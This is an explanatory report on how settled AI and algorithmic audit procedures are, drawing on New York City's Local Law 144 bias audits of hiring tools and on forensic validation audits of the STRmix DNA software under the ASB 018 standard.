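# Audit frameworks for AI systems: how settled the procedures are, and what an audit can conclude

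## What an audit is and when its procedure is settled

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It ends in a conclusion that others rely on, such as a regulator deciding whether a company has obeyed the law or a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven laws and bills in Europe and North America that call for audits or similar assessments of automated systems. But Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who had carried out audits under one of those laws, found no consensus on how auditors should work (*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024).

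In 2024 the Maryland State Police finished an audit of STRmix, a program that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA from crime scenes. An analyst enters a DNA sample and a suspect's profile, and the program returns a number for how strongly the sample points to that suspect. Prosecutors can present this number to a jury. The police laboratory concluded that STRmix had performed "as expected". It had recorded false positive rates of up to 1.3%, where the program pointed to someone whose DNA was not in the sample, and false negative rates of up to 16%, where it pointed away from someone whose DNA was.

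A reader of that report can believe its figures for the samples the laboratory tested. She has no basis for believing that a 16% miss rate is good enough, because the laboratory never stated how high a success rate it required, as Jin, Asemota and colleagues found in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026). She also can't assume that the figures hold in real cases, because analysts have to tell STRmix how many people contributed to a sample and often get this wrong, but the Maryland tests used the true number. The laboratory claimed compliance with ASB 018, the American standard for such tests, and Jin and colleagues concluded that it did comply on a generous reading of the standard.

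### The parts of an audit

The Maryland audit had a target, version 2.9.1 of STRmix, and evidence, including results from 30 two-person and 17 five-person DNA mixtures. An audit also needs a scope, meaning the uses, risks and period it covers; criteria, the requirements that the target has to meet; and an opinion, the auditor's formal conclusion on whether the target met them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for this kind of work, states that someone has to define the requirements before the audit starts, so that the auditor can collect the relevant information. Maryland's "as expected" reads like an opinion, but it was not one in this sense because it was not based on any such requirement.

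Auditors have considerable choice over an audit's scope. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks from the auditing firm Eticas, puts the typical scope of a comprehensive assessment at roughly ten to thirty risk subcategories. Two auditors who picked different subsets could both work carefully and still reach different findings about the same system.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" only for the assessment that auditors run on the model itself, such as a benchmark or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If an evaluation finds that a model refuses 97% of the dangerous requests in a test set, that result becomes audit evidence once someone independent compares the 97% with a requirement and reports whether the model met it. Lam and colleagues draw a similar distinction between risk assessments, which produce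 an open-ended list of risks, and audits, which have to produce an outcome such as a pass or a fail.

Certification is a further step, in which an outside body attests that something meets a standard, often based on an audit. *What is certification?* (2021), a page from IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives the standard definition: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Readers of a certificate may see the result without seeing how it was reached.

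Auditors also differ in how independent they are. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first party assesses its own product, a second party has an interest in the product as a user or purchaser, and a third party has neither connection. A consultant who works under the company's control still counts as a first party. The Maryland laboratory did not make STRmix but wanted to use it, so its audit was a second-party one. Cen and Alur instead call an auditor external if the audited organisation hires it, and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the organisation does not hire. An accounting firm hired by the company can therefore be a third party in the ISO/IEC vocabulary but only external in Cen and Alur's, so readers need to know which definition a "third-party audit" uses.

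Each arrangement has a drawback. Internal auditors get better access and cooperation (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, 2024), but companies rarely share the results with outsiders (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). An auditor that the company selects has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) lists this as the characteristic weakness of that model. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest and manages it partly through oversight. Cen and Alur point out that government agencies oversee auditors in some industries, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in the United States.

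An auditor can test the system directly or check tests that the company has already run. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on checking, partly because an auditor who runs the tests may be less able to judge them impartially. That concern is reasonable, but checking leaves many of the choices about what to test to the company, and Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping.

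### How much confidence an audit gives

Professional auditors offer different levels of confidence. For example, a furniture maker may want a loan from a bank that would like someone to look at the accounts first. *Choosing the Right Service* (2016), a brochure from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes the options.

In an audit, the accountant identifies where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, tests those places, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the reporting rules in all material respects. This gives the bank reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. In a review, the accountant mainly asks questions and checks whether the figures make sense, then reports whether anything suggested a material error. This gives the bank limited assurance and costs less because it involves less work. The furniture maker can also ask for agreed-upon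 procedures, such as checking the value of the stock in the warehouse. The accountant then reports the facts without offering assurance, and the bank must decide what they mean.

The same two levels of assurance apply outside finance. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, defines them through engagement risk, the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level in the circumstances". For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, but the work must still raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. Neither definition gives a percentage, so the auditor uses professional judgement to decide how much risk is acceptable.

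By this measure, the Maryland reader received something close to an agreed-upon procedures report, except that it also included a reassuring phrase. She got factual findings and had to work out what they meant herself.

### Five stages

Judgement calls can enter an audit at any point, so it helps to divide the work up. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and sorted 390 audit tools into seven stages, from discovering harms to advocacy. Jin and colleagues adapted that framework into five stages for their study of DNA software:

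1. Scope: choosing the target and the issues to investigate.
2. Identifying standards: stating the criteria or expectations that the system has to meet.
3. Performance analysis: running the evaluation and gathering data.
4. Judgement after testing: deciding what the results mean and what should follow from them.
5. Communication: documenting the design, methods and results for others.

The adaptation is loose. The original seven stages include one for data collection but none for judgement. Judgement seems to need its own stage, though, because an audit can be competent up to that point and then fail. The Maryland laboratory measured its error rates without apparent difficulty, but it had skipped setting standards and so had nothing to judge them against.

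Practitioners have many more tools for some stages of an audit than for others. Ojewale and colleagues counted more than a hundred for performance analysis and only two for communicating results.

### When a procedure is settled

A procedure is settled when competent auditors who have the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. Five questions test for this:

1. Can an auditor verify whether the target meets each criterion?
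2. Does the procedure specify the minimum work?
3. Are the auditors qualified, and does anyone oversee them?
4. Would two of them agree?
5. Has anyone measured how often the method gives the wrong answer?

Audit criteria vary widely in how easily they can be checked. In *AI auditing* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues describe a range from vague statements of principle to exact thresholds such as the four-fifths rule in hiring, under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Anyone with the data can check that with simple arithmetic. Safety has no comparable threshold. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy observe that much safety work relies on the idea that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", which gives two auditors little basis for agreement.

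ASB 018 clearly fails to set a minimum amount of work. It requires laboratories to "perform sufficient studies" but neither defines "sufficient" nor requires laboratories to define it. If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if a fault affects one in ten five-person mixtures, 17 randomly chosen tests of those mixtures would all miss it about 17% of the time, and 50 tests would all miss it about 0.5% of the time. Whether 17 tests are enough depends on how rare a fault they need to catch, which the standard does not specify.

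Lam and colleagues want auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, and to be bound by a professional code. Such training courses had only begun to appear when they wrote.

The best-known case of disagreement concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders at a higher rate than others, and argued that it discriminated. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified what fairness requires. Each side could be correct by its own definition, so more data would not have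 settled the dispute.

Error rates are the most demanding item on the list. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If the presumption is that a system complies with the law, a false positive means failing a compliant system, and a false negative means passing a noncompliant one. Setting the threshold to make one error less likely makes the other more likely. This is a useful way to make an audit's reliability explicit, but the calculation covers only sampling errors and can't show whether the auditor tested for the wrong thing. Measuring how often a whole method fails requires trying it on systems with known faults.

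AI systems differ, so a fixed checklist will suit some of them badly. The practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted frameworks to be both more standardised and more specific to context, and those wishes conflict. As a compromise, a standard can let each auditor choose a threshold and a sample size, provided that the auditor writes them down and defends them before testing starts. That change alone would make ASB 018 a good deal stronger. Financial auditing also leaves plenty to professional judgement, so the test is best read as a matter of degree.

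A settled procedure can also be a poor one. If a rule requires every auditor to compute the same uninformative ratio, they will all agree, but the reader will learn very little.

### Families of framework

Existing frameworks fall into five rough families, which differ mainly in where the criteria come from.

| Family | Source of the criteria | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory tests | A law, such as New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools | The result that the law calls for |
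| Management-system standards | A standard for how an organisation runs its processes | Audit findings, or a certificate about the organisation |
| Professional assurance | Benchmarks fixed for the engagement, under rules such as ISAE 3000 | An opinion with reasonable or limited assurance |
| Voluntary risk frameworks | Guidance such as that of NIST, the US standards institute | Often the organisation's own account of its risks |
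| Technical model audits | A technical standard, or the auditor's own choice | Test results, sometimes with a judgement |

The families overlap. Lam and colleagues, for example, take criteria from a statute and apply a procedure modelled on financial auditing. The families differ in what they leave unspecified. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow an audit against policies that the organisation wrote for itself, so a clean result may mean only that a company follows its own rules. NIST's framework covers safety, security, privacy and fairness, among other topics, but Ojewale and colleagues found its guidance on specific evaluation techniques fairly broad. They also cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for their overall protocol.

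The research literature has similar gaps. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed work on system integration audits, which examine how an AI model behaves in combination with other components, other systems and the people who use it. They found 4,182 documents through database searches in November 2024 and added 77 from their own collection, of which 58 in total qualified. They compared these 58 with three conditions from established aerospace practice: independent external auditors, a systematic process that follows a standard or certification framework, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault, so that risks from the whole system are tested on the whole system.

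The corpus met the last condition because the reviewers admitted only documents that covered more than the model. It did badly on the other two. Over half of the documents name no explicit auditor role, and nearly three-quarters take an internal approach. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and only about a third produce a pass, a fail or some other categorical result. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors working under Federal Aviation Administration certification must complete a set course in quality management before they audit.

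The comparison is a little unfair to AI because nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose or conceptualise an audit without applying an existing method, and a researcher proposing a method may not say who would carry it out. Davis and colleagues also excluded ISO and IEEE standards and searched mainly academic databases, so commercial practice could be better or worse than these figures suggest.

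## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

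New York City's law lets employers and auditors decide which applicants and groups to count, and even whether a tool needs an audit. These choices can change the result a good deal, even though the city wrote the central test as a formula, with arithmetic anyone can check, that should be among the most settled procedures in AI auditing.

### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend candidates, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which collects the law with its rules and official guidance, limits "substantially assists or replaces" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. The law can cover a tool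 that only screens résumés at an early stage, but not one that searches for people who have not applied.

The auditor must not have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors do not need a licence or the city's approval. A vendor can arrange one audit for many customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure that the audit was done.

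Before using the tool, the employer has to publish a summary of the results, including where the data came from and how each group fared. It also has to give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark, so the audit produces a measurement but no opinion on the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer can publish a very low result and keep using the tool. In one of the city's illustrations, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women reach the upper half of scores at a third of the rate of the top group. The rules attach no consequence to this. Anti-discrimination law still applies, but a different body, the Commission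 on Human Rights, handles those claims.

### The calculation

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. For tools that give scores instead, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median score of all applicants. The impact ratio is the group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

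Suppose that a tool screens applicants from three groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio with C | Impact ratio without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 30% | 1.00 | – |

Group C makes up 0.8% of the data. Under the rules, an auditor "may exclude" a category below 2% from the impact ratios if the summary gives the reason and the group's size and rate. From the same records, an auditor could therefore report a ratio for group B of 0.50 with C included or 0.75 with C excluded. The exclusion is sensible because rates for tiny groups are erratic. If the tool had selected two people from C instead of three, C's rate would have equalled A's, and B's ratio would have been 0.75 even with C included.

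The 0.75 also depends on how the auditor reads the rules, which allow leaving out C's own ratio but do not say whether C can still serve as the highest group for everyone else. Auditors seem to have read the rules on comparison groups in different ways. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits under the law that they could find up to November 2024. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group. For example, an auditor who compared everyone with A but still reported C would give C a ratio of 1.5.

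Leaving out a small group can also determine whether any ratio falls below four-fifths (0.8), the traditional warning line in American hiring. In another of the city's illustrations, the only ratio below that line is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and their ratio would have been 0.90 if it had selected one more. An auditor could leave their ratio out because they make up less than 1% of the data.

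### Choices behind the numbers

The arithmetic is simple enough to automate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the auditing firm Eticas built to do this, but reports difficulties with data requirements and reliability. Cen and Alur write that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

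The employer first decides whether the law covers its tool. It needs an audit if it gives the tool's score more weight than anything else, but probably not if it gives the score and an interview equal weight. Outsiders can rarely see these weights. Wright and colleagues searched systematically for the documents that the law requires and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright's team could not treat the missing documents as violations, because an employer that published nothing may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not apply. They called this "null compliance".

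Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The gap does not measure evasion, because the law does not cover all of that software and some of those companies may not hire in New York, but 2% still seems very low.

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and they can pool records from several employers. An employer that contributed some data or has never used the tool can rely on the pooled result. The rules set no minimum contribution and don't require the employers to have been filling similar jobs.

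Pooling employers' data can hide a large disparity at one of them. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Nine of them select 20 from each group, while the tenth selects 20 from A and 5 from B. The tenth employer's own ratio for B is 0.25, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.925. Employers set different cut-offs on the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They also found identical results in audits posted by different employers.

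If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor can use test data. The city has not said how much data is enough. The phrase is also odd, since statisticians usually call a difference between groups significant, not an audit. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. Of the 44 reports that contained the 116 audits, 16% used test data, and some of these took applicants' scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same rate, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit may satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. Some validation audits of DNA software have the same weakness.

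Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. The city's guidance forbids auditors to infer either, although Lam and colleagues report that officials suggested an exception for test data. Auditors must count these applicants but leave them out of the ratios. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for most applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing demographic data could affect a group's selection rate. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). With 100 unknown applicants in the worked example, B's rate could be from 10% to 43%. The tool might select people from B half as often, or more than twice as often, as people from A.

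Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios they could check this way. The worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

### The trouble with the median

For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences near the top, which matter to an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, imagine two groups whose scores both average 50, one tightly bunched and the other spread out. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14 and the employer sets its cut-off at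 60, about 5% of the bunched group and 24% of the other get through, a ratio of 0.20.

They also tried the metric on a recruitment company's records of 77,460 candidates. The company had ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. Comparing candidates by sex and by ethnicity for each model gave 20 settings. In four of them, the ratios at the median and at the actual cut-off fell on opposite sides of the four-fifths line for at least one group. In three of those four, the disparity showed up only at the cut-off. Under one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

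This evidence is modest because it comes from a single company and one of the three misses was nearly a tie, at 0.800 against 0.786. However, the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the median should perform well, so a more selective employer might see larger gaps.

Filippi and colleagues, whose firm sells these audits, propose two replacements. One is the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Either would suit a vendor that does not know how its customers will use the scores. When an employer has a fixed cut-off, they accept that calculating the ratio at that cut-off is better. Auditors can already do this, since the city's calculations are only a minimum.

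### What a ratio shows about discrimination

A published impact ratio is the rate at which the tool favoured one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, among the applicants the auditor counted. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish discrimination, because the gap may come from chance or from differences in relevant qualifications. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

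A low ratio can arise by chance. In the worked example without C, B's ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths. By a standard significance test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the tool were equally likely to select people from A and B.

A high ratio is not much reassurance either. The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish excellent ratios for a tool that screens out older or disabled applicants. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1 for any large group, and a tool that selected equal shares of two groups could still reject the best-qualified members of one.

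Some companies have claimed far more than this. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". They also found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Published results and enforcement

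Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their 13 reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those reports averaged about thirty ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. Neither figure applies to hiring tools in general, because an employer that expects bad results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

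Auditors interviewed by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) described serious difficulty in getting the data they needed, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. They also worried that the room for interpretation would let bad actors cherry-pick.

A review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, came close to testing whether two reviewers agree. It examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that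 these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methodology, and public posting.

Unclear rules may not fully explain the gap between one case and 17. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it may have searched less thoroughly. The 17 cases are potential violations, which the department declined to investigate in full. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that published nothing.

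The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints. It argued that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The argument about resources is fair, but a lack of complaints is little evidence of compliance when most complaints don't reach the department.

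Enforcement may have tightened in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The alert describes the department's work as a whole, and the change may or may not have reached hiring tools.

### A fuller audit of the same tools

Lam and colleagues developed a "criterion audit", which includes the city's calculation in a wider examination. The company submits documents, and the auditor checks them against 14 criteria. The auditor then verifies the evidence, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation, and publishes a finding on each criterion and an overall opinion.

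Eight of the criteria concern the calculation. They require the company to disclose and defend many of the hidden choices, such as why it used this dataset, what it counted as a positive outcome and which settings its customers can change. The company also has to report the uncertainty in its ratios and test differences in selection rates for statistical significance. If a ratio is below 0.8, the company has to justify the group's disadvantage.

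Three more criteria cover governance. Someone in the company must be accountable for bias, have influence over product changes, and have carried out those duties before the audit began. The last three criteria require a risk assessment that considers how the tool could treat people unfairly and whom it affects. The assessment can change how the auditor judges the numbers. For example, if recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio reflects that.

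An audit of this kind would probably have caught some of the worst published examples, since a company would struggle to justify random numbers as an appropriate dataset. Whether two auditors would agree on harder cases is much less clear, because the criteria rely on terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently rigorous", and Lam and colleagues did not measure how often auditors applying them reach the same answer. A tool with a ratio of 0.50 could apparently pass if the auditor accepted the company's justification.

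Employers also have little commercial reason to buy the fuller audit. The law requires neither the governance checks nor the risk assessment, so they can comply by hiring someone to do the calculation alone. Lam and colleagues, whose firm sells criterion audits, warn that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, and that an auditing firm puts its business at risk if it follows stricter independence rules than the law requires.

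## Validation audits of DNA analysis software

ASB 018, the American standard for testing DNA analysis software, lists many things that a laboratory has to examine but sets no threshold and no number of tests. New York's hiring law, by contrast, prescribes one calculation and leaves much of the choice of data to employers and auditors. Jin and colleagues compared five audits with ASB 018, including the Maryland State Police audit of STRmix. They concluded that all five could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

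### From a DNA mixture to a likelihood ratio

A swab from a gun often holds DNA from several people. The laboratory examines this DNA at specific places on the chromosomes, called loci. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent, and each allele appears as a peak on a chart. If a chart shows five peaks at one locus, at least three people contributed, because two people can supply at most four.

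Counting is harder on real charts. Two people may share an allele, so that their peaks merge into one. An allele from someone who left very little DNA may not register. The equipment also produces false peaks, which can raise the count.

The analyst decides how many people contributed and enters that number. STRmix then runs millions of simulations to find combinations of that many profiles that would explain the peaks, and calculates a likelihood ratio:

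LR = P(peaks if the suspect contributed) / P(peaks if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. The odds that he contributed also depend on how likely he was to have done so before the test, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1. If one of 10,000 people left the DNA, and each was equally likely to have done so before the test, a ratio of 1,000 raises the suspect's chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, written for organisations of defence lawyers, that juries find these ratios notoriously hard to understand.

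The ratio also depends on which alternative explanation the analyst chooses. If the analyst assumes that the alternative source is an unrelated stranger, but the DNA came from the suspect's brother, an innocent suspect can get a high ratio.

### What validation is for

Laboratories must validate the software before using it in criminal cases, by testing it on samples whose contributors they know. The developer tests it first, and each laboratory then runs its own tests because results depend on its equipment and its analysts' decisions. Jin and colleagues treat the laboratory's tests as an audit. One of the audit's main purposes is to establish which samples the software handles acceptably, such as mixtures from up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. The developers of STRmix, one such program, report that by March 2025 it was in use at 91 American laboratories and had been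 used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

ASB 018 is the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020). The board belongs to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. "Shall" marks a mandatory provision that an auditor can check. The central provision is that the laboratory's studies "shall address" four properties:

- Accuracy: whether the software gives the ratio that a manual calculation or another program would give.
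- Sensitivity: whether it supports the presence of people who did contribute.
- Specificity: whether it supports the absence of people who did not.
- Precision: how much the ratio varies when the analyst runs the same data again.

The laboratory's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the evidence of compliance. The laboratory must make that evidence available for review, but the standard does not require an outsider to approve it.

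### Reading five audits against the standard

Jin and colleagues analysed five public audit reports on STRmix, more than 280 pages in total. Two came from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021), and the others from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County in Florida (2019) and Maryland (2024). The researchers extracted every "shall" that applied to a laboratory's own validation. Where the wording was ambiguous, they generally took the most permissive reading:

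| What the laboratory has to do | What was enough on the permissive reading |
|---|---|
| "Address" sensitivity | Any part of the report addresses it |
| Perform "sufficient studies" of variability | A test with two samples that captures one source of variability |
| Evaluate the inputs that users choose | Any experiment that changes one input |
| "Consider" the effect of miscounting contributors | Any discussion of its effect on the software's behaviour |
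| Evaluate whether the sample types and numbers suit the intended use | A claim in the report that the samples are appropriate |

A laboratory could not fail two of the other provisions. They restrict the laboratory to conditions that the developer's testing covered, but the standard defines that testing so broadly that the laboratory's own study would count as part of it.

#### Scope

Palm Beach and Maryland both gave the software the true number of contributors when they measured error rates. New York's 2021 audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Several false negatives occurred in mixtures where the estimate was too low.

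ASB 018 covers performance and user inputs in separate provisions, so it allows laboratories to measure error rates using the true number of contributors. A laboratory can then change that number in another experiment and see whether the likelihood ratios rise or fall. This meets both provisions without showing how often a wrong number produces a wrong answer, because the provision on miscounting only requires the laboratory to "consider" the effect.

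The standard also requires test samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework, but it does not require the laboratory to describe that casework in writing, and none of the five laboratories did. Only Colorado and Maryland made mixtures specifically to test relatives, although laboratories often encounter them and they are more likely to produce false positives.

It is unclear whether the laboratories did all the testing. A memo at the front of the Colorado report indicates that the developer submitted the summary and the data files. Most of the requirements in ASB 018 apply to "studies", and the standard doesn't specify who must carry them out, so an audit that looks like a customer's check on a product may be partly the developer's own work.

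#### Criteria

The standard defines validation as showing that a process meets its "predetermined specifications", but it does not require laboratories to set any. They only have to "address" the four properties. Instead of specifications, the reports used words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive". New York's 2016 audit found that repeated runs gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other, except for a four-person mixture, and described the values as close. Because the standard required no preset limit, Maryland could describe its 16% miss rate as expected.

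#### Performance

The amount of testing varied widely. New York's 2021 audit tested sensitivity and specificity on 169 two-person and 40 five-person mixtures, while Maryland's used 30 and 17. If a laboratory tests 30 randomly chosen two-person mixtures and sees no errors, it can rule out an error rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. With 169 mixtures, it can rule out a rate above about 2%. These figures are optimistic because laboratory-made mixtures are not a random sample of casework.

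Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample, and New York tested it on eight samples of two to five people. ASB 018 permits a test set as small as Maryland's because it does not define "sufficient". All five audits tested accuracy only on DNA from a single person, although the standard lists some two-person mixtures as suitable.

#### Judgement

None of the audits used the errors it found to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory could analyze with STRmix. New York's 2016 report describes false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado responded to several false negatives by advising caution. The 2021 New York report claims that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts do.

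Some laboratories set a range of likelihood ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that they would report as inconclusive. This protects suspects from weak false positives, but not from false positives with very high ratios, which can arise when an innocent person shares many alleles with a real contributor. ASB 018 mentions a system's "limitations" but does not define the term or require the laboratory to list them.

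#### Communication

Outsiders would struggle to check much of this. The reports often describe their test samples only as "varying" in the amount of DNA or the overlap between profiles. New York's 2016 report states that people who had not contributed received very low ratios or zero, but its plots show several false positives, and it does not give the exact values. The standard uses "shall" when it requires laboratories to document and keep their studies, but "it is incumbent upon" for making the results useful to third parties.

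These audits still matter for current cases. NYC OCME's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Standard Operating Instructions* (2026), which took effect in May, cover the same version that the city's laboratory audited in 2021.

### How compliance and purpose come apart

To find out where software stops being reliable, a laboratory has to state which samples it intends to analyse, decide what performance is acceptable, test the software across that range of samples, and identify where it falls short. Of these steps, ASB 018 requires only the testing. An auditor can therefore confirm that a laboratory met every provision without a judge being able to tell which samples the software handles badly.

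This argument depends on identifying the standard's purpose correctly. The standard does not state its goals explicitly, so Jin and colleagues inferred them from its text and from AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*. They took the idea of a range of usable DNA profiles largely from the factsheet, part of a series that AAFS does not intend as interpretation of its standards. That is a weak reason to dismiss the goal, however, because ASB 018 itself defines a laboratory's validation as including "the determination of limitations of the system".

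### Validated limits in court

Courts have decided cases based on the stated limits of a laboratory's validation. In 2020, police in San Diego found a handgun in a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people. The police laboratory's analyst judged that the gun had DNA from five people on it, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors and treated six-person samples as unsuitable for comparison.

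In *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, Curiel (2024) excluded the STRmix result because the sample may well have contained DNA from six or more people. A defence expert had counted twelve peaks at several loci. The car's occupants also included a mother and daughter, whom nobody had mentioned to the analyst and whose shared alleles could hide further peaks. The prosecution argued that the result was still reliable because miscounting contributors generally makes STRmix's results more conservative. The judge answered that none of the studies had tested this on six-person mixtures. He added that the laboratory's own practice was inconsistent with the prosecution's theory, since it refused to run six-person samples as if they had five contributors.

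The defence would have had a much harder case without that written limit. But the limit seems to mark where the laboratory's testing stopped rather than where the results became unacceptable. In the laboratory's own validation study, the analyst miscounted the contributors in 45% of the five-person mixtures, yet the limit still allowed five contributors. Applying any such limit also depends on the analyst counting the contributors correctly.

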